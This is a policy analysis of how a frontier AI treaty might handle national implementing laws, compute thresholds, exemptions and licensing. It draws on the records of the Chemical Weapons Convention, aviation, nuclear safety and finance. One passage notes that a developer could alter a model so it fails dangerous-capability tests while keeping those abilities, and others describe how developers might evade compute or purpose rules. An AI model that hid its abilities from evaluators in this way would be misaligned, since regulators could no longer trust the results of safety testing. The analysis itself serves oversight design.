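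Compute thresholds would probably need to change more often than a list of chemicals. Suppose an AI treaty body lowered the threshold for a licence from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. If states updated their laws at the same pace as they did for the chemical amendment, then five years later more than half of the States parties could still allow Tarn's smaller run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP without a licence.

### The 2003 action plan

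In October 2003, the annual conference of States parties adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). About a third of States parties then reported having laws that covered all the key areas. The plan required each state that was behind to set its own realistic target dates for naming a national authority, passing the necessary laws and sending the full text to the OPCW. The overall deadline was November 2005.

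To help governments meet the deadline, OPCW staff offered technical support to any that asked, within the limits of the regular budget and voluntary contributions from states. States with good laws advised others on drafting theirs. Governments had until March 2004 to say what help they needed or could give, and the staff reported on progress to every second session of the Executive Council. The plan did not specify any penalty, and the conference promised only to decide in 2005 on "any appropriate measures", if necessary.

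In November 2005, the conference called the plan a success and extended it. It acknowledged in the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) that a "sizeable number" of states still had work to do, and asked them for plans to finish by the following year's session. The Council would consult any state that sent no information and ask it to correct the situation. According to the OPCW's 2009 status report, 60 states had never submitted any account of their measures, two more than a year earlier.

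It is hard to say whether the plan worked. The apparent improvement was large, from about a third of members in 2003 to 107 of 189 in 2013, but the parties changed the criteria in 2013 because they considered the old ones obsolete and ineffective, and the 107 is itself doubtful. States had also been under pressure from Resolution 1540 to pass the same laws since 2004. Reporting certainly improved, and by July 2025, 184 states had informed the OPCW of their measures at least once and 159 had supplied the text of some or all of them.

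Progress on the laws themselves has been slow since then. If the 2013 figure is correct, 24 more states completed their laws in about twelve years, or two a year. If no more than 95 states actually had complete laws in 2013, the rate is closer to three a year. At either rate, the remaining 62 states would need another twenty to thirty years.

Parties have complied most with the action plan's simplest request, which was to name a national authority. By 2025, all 193 had done so except Somalia. A minister can usually do this by letter, without parliament. But an authority may have little control over what it is responsible for. In January 2026, according to the OPCW, its inspectors went to a site near Aleppo in Syria to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Officials from the Syrian national authority who accompanied them said that the cylinders were gone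 and that they did not know where they were. The next day, the government said that someone had removed the cylinders in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Syria was emerging from a civil war, so the case is extreme. Still, without a statute behind it, a national authority for AI could not make Tarn answer a question about its chips.

### Why laws are missing, and whether AI would differ

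The usual explanation, that small administrations lack lawyers and time, is only partly right. More than half of the African parties lacked complete laws in 2025, while all 23 in Eastern Europe had them, and governments told the OPCW about high staff turnover, poor record-keeping and a lack of people who could draft the law. But tiny Nauru, Niue and Palau had complete laws, while Iceland had a partial one and Kenya, an original member, had none. Of the 27 states without a law, 25 had a draft. Most of them were stuck at a later stage, where ministries disagree or an election brings in politicians who have never heard of the convention. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia had abandoned their drafts and planned to start again.

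Lack of staff would matter little for the few states that host frontier developers, since the United States and China have plenty of people who can draft a statute. But they can still be late. The CWC entered into force for the United States in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not issue the main regulations for industry until the end of December 1999. Tarn could have completed its 120-day run eight times in those 32 months.

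A second cause is that most countries have no relevant industry. A busy parliament will put off a law on chemicals that nobody in the country makes, and several governments told the OPCW that the law was a low priority. This reasoning is already risky for chemical weapons, because the states without a law in 2025 included Libya and Syria, which have both had chemical weapons programmes.

Nearly all frontier AI developers work in a handful of countries, and a state without large data centres would have nothing to license when the treaty entered into force. That could change within months, because Tarn could ship 20,000 H100s to such a state, or rent them there. If building the data centre took four months, as it did for the fastest frontier facility so far, and the training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP took another 72 days, the model would be finished in a little over six months. Passing a national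 law can take much longer. The Marshall Islands joined the CWC in 2004 and passed its law in 2025.

Tarn's home state might still have jurisdiction, but a clause copied from Article VII would extend its criminal law abroad only to natural persons who hold its nationality. That would cover Tarn's managers if they are citizens, but not a foreign subsidiary or foreign staff who run the training abroad. An AI treaty would have to name companies and the subsidiaries they control to require home states to regulate them everywhere.

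Article VII of the CWC is fairly specific, yet dozens of states have failed to do even what it spells out, so vague wording explains only part of the treaty's record. Wording does matter for judging whether a state's laws are adequate. The parties to the CWC took until 2013 to agree on the list of initial measures that the OPCW now uses, and the BWC still has no such list. Lacking an agreed list would be a more serious problem for AI, because legislatures have little experience of licensing training runs.

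The lack of a deadline and the lack of a consequence are harder to separate. The CWC set no deadline for passing the national law, though it gave states 30 days to submit their first declarations. The action plan set one six years late, and states that missed it faced no consequence. The conference can restrict a member's rights if the member fails to correct a problem when the Council asks. It used this power against Syria in 2021, over chemical attacks and an incomplete declaration, but it has never punished a state simply for having no law. Expelling or suspending sixty members for slow legislation would damage the organisation more than it would damage those members.

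AI could be different, because the states that matter are few and want things from one another. If China passed its law and the United States did not, China would notice at once and could stop performing its own duties. That pressure is much stronger than any Kenya faces over its chemical law. But it would not affect a small state that had promised little and was selling cheap electricity to developers.

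### What a drafter can take from the record

A deadline in the treaty text is better than one added later, but experience with the CWC suggests that a deadline alone achieves little. The strongest form of the duty makes passing the law a condition of joining. Britain chose to pass its Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, before ratifying the CWC the next month. A clause requiring this might read: "A State may deposit its instrument of ratification only when a law containing the measures in Annex A is in force on its territory." Such a rule would have prevented the 18-month period, beginning in 1997, when the United States had duties under the CWC but no statute to carry them out.

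The drawback is that if certain states must also ratify the treaty before it enters into force, any of them can delay it by failing to legislate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. For an AI treaty the list could be far shorter, perhaps the five or six states with the most compute, but the United States and China could each still block it.

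Demanding the same of every other state makes little sense. The CWC sets minimum duties for all states and further duties for those with declarable plants, and an AI treaty could do the same. A state with no large data centre would pass a short law that named its national authority, banned large training runs without a licence and let a minister issue regulations. It would need the full licensing law before anyone switched on a large cluster of chips there. Until that law passed, the government could use existing powers, such as refusing planning permission or a grid connection. As long as someone notices the cluster, this closes the gap in the example of Tarn's 20,000 chips.

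A model law would help more with the short version than with the full one, because legal systems differ more than drafters expect. The OPCW found that some states could not put all of the convention's definitions into their laws, either because of their drafting style or because the law was a general one, such as a penal code. Since 2013 it has been moving from a single approach for all states to advice for each country. An AI treaty could attach a model law and let states depart from it, provided their own law met every requirement on a fixed list. Every version should refer to the treaty body's current compute thresholds or, where a constitution rules that out, let a minister adopt new ones by regulation.

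Assistance seems worth its modest cost, although the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. In the year to July 2025, the OPCW reviewed draft or existing laws from six states and paired experienced national authorities with newer ones, such as India's with Kenya's. In July 2025 it brought a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to The Hague for three days of meetings about their bill, and the OPCW reports that the law passed in September. The programme is for countries that are already close to passing a law, so the visit may have added little. But the case does show that a small state can pass a law in two months, less time than it takes to build a data centre, once it has a finished bill and some members of parliament who understand it.

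The largest open question is whether trade would work as an incentive. None of the three weapons instruments makes ordinary trade depend on whether a state has passed the required law, though the CWC does restrict some chemical trade with states outside it. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, comes closer. Its secretariat sorts national laws into three classes, and the parties can recommend suspending wildlife trade with a state whose law falls short. An AI treaty could limit imports of advanced chips to members whose law was in force. That would put pressure on states that wanted to build large data centres, but not on others. It would not work on a state that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does.

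Someone must decide whether a state's law is good enough to earn any such benefit, and a form filled in by the government itself should not be sufficient evidence when billions of dollars of chips depend on the decision. The treaty body's lawyers would have to read the statute and regulations, then confirm that the national authority had staff and a budget. They could begin with the states that have the most chips. Suppose 100 states join and 95 pass complete laws, but the other five host half of all AI compute. By the OPCW's count, 95% of members would have complied, even though half of all AI compute would be in states without complete laws. The treaty body should therefore publish both the share of members with complete laws and the share of compute located in those states.

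## Deciding which training runs, facilities and developers are covered

Even a complete national law will miss dangerous work if the treaty describes that work badly. A developer has to know whether it needs a licence before it switches on its chips, and the national authority has to know which companies to watch. Both depend on the trigger, the fact that brings a duty into effect. Most published proposals use training compute, measured in FLOP, but a treaty could also use the number of chips in one place, the measured abilities of a model, the size of the company, or a combination of these.

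### Candidate triggers

Governments worry mainly about what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training on that basis. They use FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Belfield adds that people often discover an ability only after training, or even after release, by which time someone may already have stolen the model. So a duty to obtain a licence before training cannot depend on the model's test results, though duties that apply later can. If Tarn tests its unfinished model on day 60 of a 120-day training run and the score passes an agreed level, the treaty could require Tarn to tighten security from that day or halt training.

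Tarn can calculate a run's total FLOP in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned number of days, but this figure is only loosely related to danger. Grok 4, from xAI, had more initial training data than any earlier model, yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* it did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

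Other governments would also struggle to estimate from outside how much compute a training run used. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimates the compute of some undisclosed runs from the models' test scores, and in trials its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025 it listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that were probably below but could not be ruled out. A breach near a threshold would therefore show up only in the developer's own records.

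The number of chips at a site is easier to establish in advance, because they are installed before training begins. But a large site can pass a training threshold very quickly. Epoch AI puts the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of full speed, it would perform 10^24 FLOP in about an hour. The same chips can spend the rest of the year answering customers' questions, so inspectors can use a chip count to decide where to look but can learn little else from it.

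Published accounts show a company's size, and Belfield expects frontier rules to concern only five to ten very large companies. California's frontier AI law combines a revenue test with a compute threshold for some of its duties. A size test alone would miss much AI development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A state laboratory has no revenue, and Tarn could put its training run in a new subsidiary that also has no revenue.

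Applying the test to a whole company helps cover experiments that a limit on single training runs can miss. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run of its main model became smaller.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Covers | Misses |
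|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Yes, from the developer's plan | Large runs by anyone | Efficient small runs, experiments, heavy computing when people use the model |
| Chips in one place | Yes | Sites able to train at scale | Runs spread over many small sites |
| Measured abilities | No | Dangerous models of any size, once someone tests them | Untested models, and abilities that testers fail to bring out |
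| Company size | Yes | All work by the largest developers | State laboratories, start-ups and new subsidiaries |

A sensible combination would base licences on training FLOP, facility declarations on chips, and conditions during and after a run on test results. Company size suits duties that concern the whole organisation, such as security. The drafter should join the triggers with "or". If a run needed a licence only when it exceeded 10^26 FLOP *and* the company's revenue exceeded some figure, a subsidiary with low revenue would be exempt.

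### The arithmetic of MIRI's limits

The MIRI draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans those above 10^24. It sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Any group of chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues chose the chip limit to fit the training limits. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on 16-bit numbers. They assume that a developer achieves half of that, which they call realistic but optimistic. The speed of 16 chips is then

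16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At this speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP takes about two years. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of full speed, as in the earlier examples, the same chips would need 18 days and five years, respectively.

A developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half a 16-bit operation. The draft rules this out by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

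Few developers would wait two years for one model. Epoch AI considers training runs longer than about nine months a poor choice, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. The chip limit therefore protects the main ceiling fairly well.

The 16-chip threshold for declaring clusters does little to enforce the limit on further training of existing models, since 16 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Someone with a freely downloadable model and about $500,000 of hardware (at 2025 prices) could exceed the limit without owning a cluster that had to be declared, although the chips' limited memory would make the very largest models awkward to train. Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possible lower threshold, but that would only extend the time to 146 days, and they already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

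The definition of a training run also leaves open whether successive rounds of training on the same model are added together. Twelve rounds of 9 × 10^21 FLOP on an old model would each stay below the monitoring threshold, yet together they would exceed 10^23. A drafter can fix this by treating all training that a model receives after the treaty takes effect as a single run.

### Why the ban starts below existing models

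The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its data is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a newer New York Times estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations to train, almost a thousand times MIRI's ceiling.

| | Training FLOP | Time on 16 H100s, by MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
| Ban on further training of old models | 10^23 | 73 days |
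| Ban on new training | 10^24 | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 40 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | nearly 2,000 years |

Scher and colleagues describe the ceiling as slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, and give the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as their example. That description is fair for unusually efficient models, but Grok 4 had already used 500 times as much training compute as the ceiling allows.

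They propose such a low ceiling mainly because no one knows how much training is dangerous, and they consider a ceiling that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also want a margin in case training methods improve. As a precedent for limits below existing levels, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

The comparison with warships holds only in part, because nobody would scrap existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to stop large modifications to these models.

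Low thresholds cover many more organisations. Epoch AI's 2024 data included 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, almost half of them with downloadable weights. Epoch AI warns that at thresholds this low, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections. Inspectors would have to approve each new run of this size, and runs a tenth as large.

### What wears a threshold down

On average, better methods are estimated to cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, but progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. A treaty body can plan for steady improvement, but after a jump like that, its threshold could be far too high before anyone had measured the change.

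Training after the initial stage had a similar effect in 2024 and 2025. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on the initial stage as on later rounds. Then they began using reinforcement learning to produce models that reason at length. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning let developers cut initial training compute about tenfold for the same performance, though the figure is rough and varies by test. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks.

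Suppose the licensing threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and under the old approach Tarn needs 2 × 10^26 for initial training and 2 × 10^24 for later rounds. A tenfold saving on the first stage cuts the total to 2.2 × 10^25, so Tarn no longer needs a licence for a model of the same ability. Epoch AI expected this saving to run out as later rounds took up a larger share of compute, and predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. If the New York Times figure is right, GPT-6 did need more. A threshold can therefore fail to cover capable models for a year or two, even if training runs grow over the long term.

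Compute is harder to count when a model is trained to copy a stronger one. A developer can train a small model on answers written by a large one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. If it does, a hospital that trains a small model on a few thousand answers from GPT-6 Astra would be counted as having a model of nearly 10^27 FLOP. If it does not, Tarn can give a small model much of a frontier model's ability at a small fraction of the cost. A better rule would count the compute used to write the answers and require approval for any large-scale training on the output of a model above the threshold. The list of approved techniques in the MIRI draft covers ways of generating data, so inspectors could refuse such a run, but only above 10^22 FLOP.

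Spreading a run over many sites helps a developer evade a chip limit more than a FLOP limit. If Tarn put 16 H100s in each of 100 rented offices, the 1,600 chips would cost about $50 million and could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a week, or about 15 days if slow connections halved their speed. This would be illegal under the MIRI draft, which counts chips networked to work together as one cluster wherever they are, but someone would have to detect the violation. The draft also restricts research into distributed training. Outside such an agreement, developers have commercial reasons to improve distributed training, and Epoch AI mentions spreading runs across more clusters as one way to keep increasing compute once runs stop getting longer.

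A finished model can also perform better when its operator lets it compute for longer on each problem or runs many copies together. Neither counts as training. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for AI computing capacity overall. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty body would track new ways to improve existing models' performance and could lower the training thresholds in response. But a lower threshold has no effect on models that have already been trained, so covering heavy use would require separate rules on running models.

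### Changing the number

Drafters disagree about whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield says the 10^26 FLOP threshold should rise, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Scher and colleagues would lower theirs if methods improved. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that kept pace with this growth would reach 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP after three years. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell to a third of its previous value each year, a threshold tied to that level would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period, more than 3,000 times lower.

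A treaty meant to prevent catastrophes should cover models based on their capabilities rather than their size relative to other models, since a dangerous model does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one. Regulators' caseload would then grow. Even with a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects that the number above 10^26 will grow from about 30 at the start of 2027 to over 200 by 2030. National authorities could manage this growth with a short procedure for runs that closely resemble ones they have already licensed.

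| Way to change a threshold | Speed | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the treaty | Often years | Usually each state's own approval, sometimes by its parliament |
| Change a technical annex | About nine months under the CWC's procedure | Silence counts as approval, and an objection sends the matter to the full conference |
| Temporary order by the treaty body | The same day | None at first, then confirmation by the body's political council |

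Amending the treaty would give states the most control, but it is the least suitable way to update what the treaty covers. Parties have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. Scher and colleagues suggest the Chemical Weapons Convention's separate, easier procedure for technical changes as a possible model. When the convention's Executive Council recommends such a change, states have 90 days to object, and the change takes effect 180 days after they are notified of its approval. Over those nine months, at the average rate of progress, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by more than half.

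Temporary orders can cover the gap before a permanent change takes effect, but only if they last long enough. The MIRI draft's 30-day limit works there because two governments can confirm the order directly. In a treaty that used the CWC's procedure, a 30-day order would lapse eight months before the permanent change took effect. A nine-month limit would be more suitable. Orders should only be able to lower a threshold, so that one official could not legalise a run that the parties had banned. A company that is halfway through a run when an order lowers the threshold should be allowed to save its unfinished model and apply for a licence.

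The parties could avoid some of these decisions by agreeing in advance that the threshold falls each year to a third of its previous value unless they vote to keep it unchanged. Developers would know the figures years ahead, and deadlock would no longer weaken the treaty. If progress in methods slowed, however, the rule would soon cover harmless work, and a state that liked the restriction could block any attempt to relax it.

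### Exemptions

The lower a treaty's thresholds, the more it needs exemptions. In mid-2025, Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed biology, audio, game-playing or image-generation models above 10^25 FLOP. A few video generators, such as OpenAI's Sora, probably were above it. A treaty with that threshold would have had almost no medical models to exempt. A treaty with thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could delay or ban software that reads scans or steers cars, with little gain in safety.

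Under the MIRI draft, the treaty body can exempt a training run above the ceiling by permitting it under the body's own oversight, or exempt a run between the monitoring threshold and the ceiling by presuming approval. The second exemption carries less risk because inspectors still see the run and can override the presumption if something looks wrong.

Developers could exploit an exemption based on a model's purpose, because a purpose is easy to claim. Suppose Tarn applies to train a "clinical assistant" with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 99% goes on general text and computer code and 1% on medical records. The result would be essentially a general-purpose model with some extra medical knowledge. A safer exemption would depend on the training data and on what the model can produce. It would exclude Tarn's assistant but cover a driving system that is trained only on camera images and other sensor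 data and outputs only steering and braking commands.

Narrow models can be dangerous too, particularly in biology, where a model that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin. States should therefore still declare exempt runs, and medical and biological ones should go through a safety review. The exemption should cover only the purpose and data in the application. If Tarn later trained its driving model on text and code, all of the model's earlier training would count towards the threshold.

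## How far licensing criteria should be common to all parties

A treaty that requires licences for certain training runs must also settle how demanding those licences should be, because a state could otherwise meet its duty to license by approving every applicant. Drafters therefore have to decide how much of the licensing decision to fix in the treaty and how much to leave to each national authority.

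### What a licence attaches to, and what the holder must show

National laws use the word "licence" loosely, and some schemes called "registration" involve a full review, as Guha and colleagues' *AI Regulation* notes. A treaty should define a licence by the authority's power to refuse it.

AI licences could take four forms. A developer licence covers the whole company, including its management, security and risk handling. A run licence covers one training run, a site licence covers a data centre, and a release licence lets the company offer a model to customers or publish its weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that release licences most resemble the licences in other high-risk industries. A release licence alone comes late, because companies use models internally and try them on small groups before release, and thieves can steal them during that time. *Entity-Based Regulation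 in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. The types can be combined, so that a company holds a standing developer licence, trains only at licensed sites and applies separately for each large run.

Most proposals would require the applicant to show some or all of five things. The first is a risk assessment, often in the form of a safety case, which identifies the hazards and argues from evidence that the protections are sufficient. Second, the applicant must protect the model's weights from theft. Belfield uses a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached it. Third, independent evaluators must be able to test the model, sometimes as an ordinary user would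 and sometimes with access to the weights. Fourth, the company must report incidents. Fifth, it must be able to halt a run or cut off access to a released model.

### One application, from filing to withdrawal

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a complete licensing procedure, adapted from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It applies to runs above 10^26 FLOP, so it would cover Tarn's 120-day run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

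Tarn first reports how much compute it plans to use, and the authority appoints a board of inspectors and outside experts. The application describes the model and its training data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of each site. It also predicts what the model will be able to do at set points during training, with margins of error. These predictions determine how much protection the run needs. Tarn pays for unnecessary security if it overestimates the model's abilities, and risks a pause if it underestimates them. The board can refuse the application if it cannot verify Tarn's reasoning. It can also license the run at only one of two proposed data centres.

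Suppose that on day 40 the unfinished model already matches the best models in the world and is still improving quickly. *Certified Safe* gives a case like this as grounds for a forced pause. Tarn must revise its predictions and raise its security to the level they require. The board then considers whether it would have licensed the run based on the revised predictions. If not, it can keep the run paused.

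While the chips are working, the authority also lists the requirements the model must meet for release, and Tarn plans an experiment for each. After day 120, Tarn carries out the experiments and the authority repeats a sample, ideally without telling Tarn in advance which ones. If the model fails a requirement, Tarn can offer more evidence, retrain the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower licence, perhaps for use by its own staff only. Any use that the release licence does not list is illegal. Once it has the licence, Tarn must report incidents and allow inspections and new tests, and the authority can fine it or suspend or revoke the licence.

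Revoking a licence has little effect if the company ignores the order. *Certified Safe* relies on inspections and penalties, but chips could also enforce a revocation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes digital keys that unlock a chip for a fixed amount of computation, after which it slows down or stops until the operator gets a new key. If each set of keys covered a tenth of Tarn's run, the chips would stop within 12 days of the authority refusing to issue more. Neither method can recall weights that Tarn has already published.

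### Three ways to write the duty

A treaty could list the tests, pass marks and security controls in an annex and have every authority apply them. Companies would then have no reason to move except to find an authority that enforced the list badly. Governments would give up much of their control over licensing decisions, and the same wording would have different effects in different countries' courts. American developers might argue that the First Amendment protects their models as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects licensing to survive such a challenge, partly because licensing procedures give applicants legal safeguards. In Germany, a company that contests the withdrawal of its licence can usually keep operating until a court rules, unless the authority orders immediate effect. A treaty rule that withdrawals take effect at once would therefore require different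 legislation in each country.

The unsettled science of testing is a bigger problem for detailed criteria. In June 2026, the former White House adviser Dean Ball warned in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in Hyperdimensional, that a safety standard written then might be irrelevant by September. A technical annex that takes nine months to change, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's does, could not keep up. A shared list of tests also gives every developer the same target. As Guha and colleagues point out, a developer could subtly alter a model so that it fails a test for dangerous abilities while retaining them.

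At the opposite extreme, the treaty could require a licence and leave its content to each state. Every legal system could accommodate that, and authorities could try different tests and learn from one another. But a state could issue licences in a day to attract data centres. If Tarn's chips cost $12 billion and lose their value over four years, leaving them idle costs about $8 million a day, or roughly $740 million over a 90-day review. Tarn could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers during the review, but it would still have reason to prefer a faster authority. It is uncertain how many developers would move, since staff and investors are harder to relocate than computing, but for a single training run Tarn would only need to rent chips abroad.

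A common minimum that states may exceed is a middle option between these two. If the minimum review took 30 days and Tarn's home authority took 90, moving to a state that applied only the minimum would save Tarn 60 days rather than 90. The minimum could cover matters that change slowly, such as who tests a model, what access they get and who can halt a run. The treaty body would publish the tests as guidance and update it often. Each state could meet the minimum through its own courts and procedures. A common minimum is probably the best choice for a frontier AI treaty, although it will be only as strict as the least willing important government accepts.

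### Aviation, nuclear safety and finance

International aviation has combined common standards with national discretion since the 1944 Chicago Convention. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standards. A state that cannot or will not follow one may file a "difference" with ICAO, and its own rule can be looser or stricter than the standard. ICAO also audits each state's oversight of aviation using a fixed set of questions and scores the state by the share it answers satisfactorily.

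ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of 68.67% for audits from 2022 to 2024. States did worst at resolving safety problems (57.14%), followed by continuing surveillance (63.07%) and qualified technical staff (63.21%). ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* gives a world average of 69% for 2025, with the same three areas the weakest. Surveillance and resolving safety problems both come after an authority has issued a licence, so an AI treaty that checked only the licensing procedure would miss them.

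Audits can lead to improvement. Nigeria raised its score from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026 by working through the auditors' findings, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*. But audits are infrequent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audit activities in 2025, with seven postponements, 2,862 new findings and 985 closed ones. At that rate ICAO would need almost ten years to reach each of its 193 members once. Results do not expire, though the programme's new deputy director wants to explore time limits. For AI, even a three-year-old audit would be weak evidence of whether an authority could assess current models.

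Nuclear safety comes closer to a bare duty to license. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires a licence to run a nuclear power plant, as well as inspections and powers to revoke licences, but it leaves the detailed safety requirements to each state. Every three years the parties submit reports and question one another about them. This peer review produces no score, so there is no compliance rate to compare with ICAO's. The convention requires states to effectively separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but Japan took part while its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that the regulator and the operator had colluded. Switzerland later proposed a binding safety objective for the design of plants, but the parties could not agree on it and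 in 2015 adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

Peer review may still suit reactors better than AI. An operator cannot move a reactor to a country with laxer rules, and the state that licenses it usually has the most to lose from an accident. Tarn, however, can train its models in another country, and a model stolen from its data centre could do harm anywhere.

In finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets 40 recommendations against money laundering and rates a country's laws separately from their results. In its own 2022 review, 76% of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and procedures, up from 36% in 2012, but results lagged far behind. About half the countries had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% did so effectively. Large jurisdictions can also fall short. In 2014, assessors from the Basel Committee, which sets minimum capital standards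 for banks, graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, although several EU countries sit on the committee.

An AI treaty body should read actual licensing files as well as statutes. It could choose five licences from each authority, look at what the applicant submitted and see whether anyone checked it. If an authority had approved all 40 applications it received without adding any conditions, the treaty body would have good reason to look more closely. Unlike aviation's rules, the treaty should let states depart from the common criteria for frontier training runs only by being stricter, since developers would seek out any state with looser criteria.

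### Minimum criteria that inspectors could apply now

Aircraft rules include objective criteria. *Certified Safe* quotes US regulations that require a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet after take-off, and emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Nobody can yet write an equally firm rule for whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. A first set of minimum criteria should therefore rely mainly on what an inspector can observe, as in this sample with illustrative figures.

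| Sample minimum criterion | Can an inspector check it objectively today? |
|---|---|
| The applicant states the planned FLOP, chips, sites and dates, and keeps records of the run | Yes, with access to the records and sites |
| A named executive signs a risk assessment covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Yes for its existence and coverage, no for its quality |
| Weights stay on listed systems that meet RAND level 3 before training starts | Partly: inspectors can examine controls and hire people to attack them, but a failed attack does not prove security |
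| Evaluators independent of the applicant get 30 days with the model, including its weights, before release | Yes for the access, no for whether the results show that the model is safe |
| The applicant predicts test scores at four points in training and reports the actual ones | Yes for the comparison, partly for whether the scores reflect real ability |
| The applicant reports serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes for the timing of reports, no for incidents it conceals |
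| In a drill, staff halt the run within an hour and save the unfinished model | Yes |
| The applicant can cut off all access to a released model within a day | Yes if customers reach it through the company's servers; impossible once the weights are public |

The national authority would still judge whether a model is safe enough, because none of these criteria determines that. It should give written reasons for every decision and send them to the treaty body. Authorities should also be free to add requirements for unusual designs, as the FAA did when it attached 32 special conditions to its certification of the Airbus A380.

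Even criteria that look objective will leave some national discretion. A drill is easy to observe, but someone has to choose its date, and a company that knows the date can rehearse. The minimum should therefore specify who chooses the date and how much notice the company receives.

### When one party's licence counts in another

Under mutual recognition, a licence from one State party is valid in the others. Without it, a company releasing a model in 40 countries might need 40 licences and have to give the model's weights to 40 groups of evaluators, which would increase the risk of theft. An AI treaty could follow the Chicago Convention, which requires states to recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness and crew licences if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

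Mutual recognition also makes the weakest authority more important. If 30 parties accept one another's licences, Tarn needs to persuade only the most lenient one. Recognition is therefore safe only if the authorities have examined the same version of the model, with comparable access, and required the same security. The issuing authority must also keep supervising the company and promptly tell the others about incidents and withdrawals.

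Scholefield and colleagues expect that AI safety institutes would have to accept one another's evaluation results, because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. States could accept each other's results without accepting each other's licences. Britain and Japan, for example, might agree that a model gives a novice some help with a dangerous experiment but disagree about whether that risk is acceptable. A treaty could start with mutual recognition of test results and security inspections, and leave each state to decide on releases within its borders. States could later recognise developer licences from authorities that had passed a recent audit.

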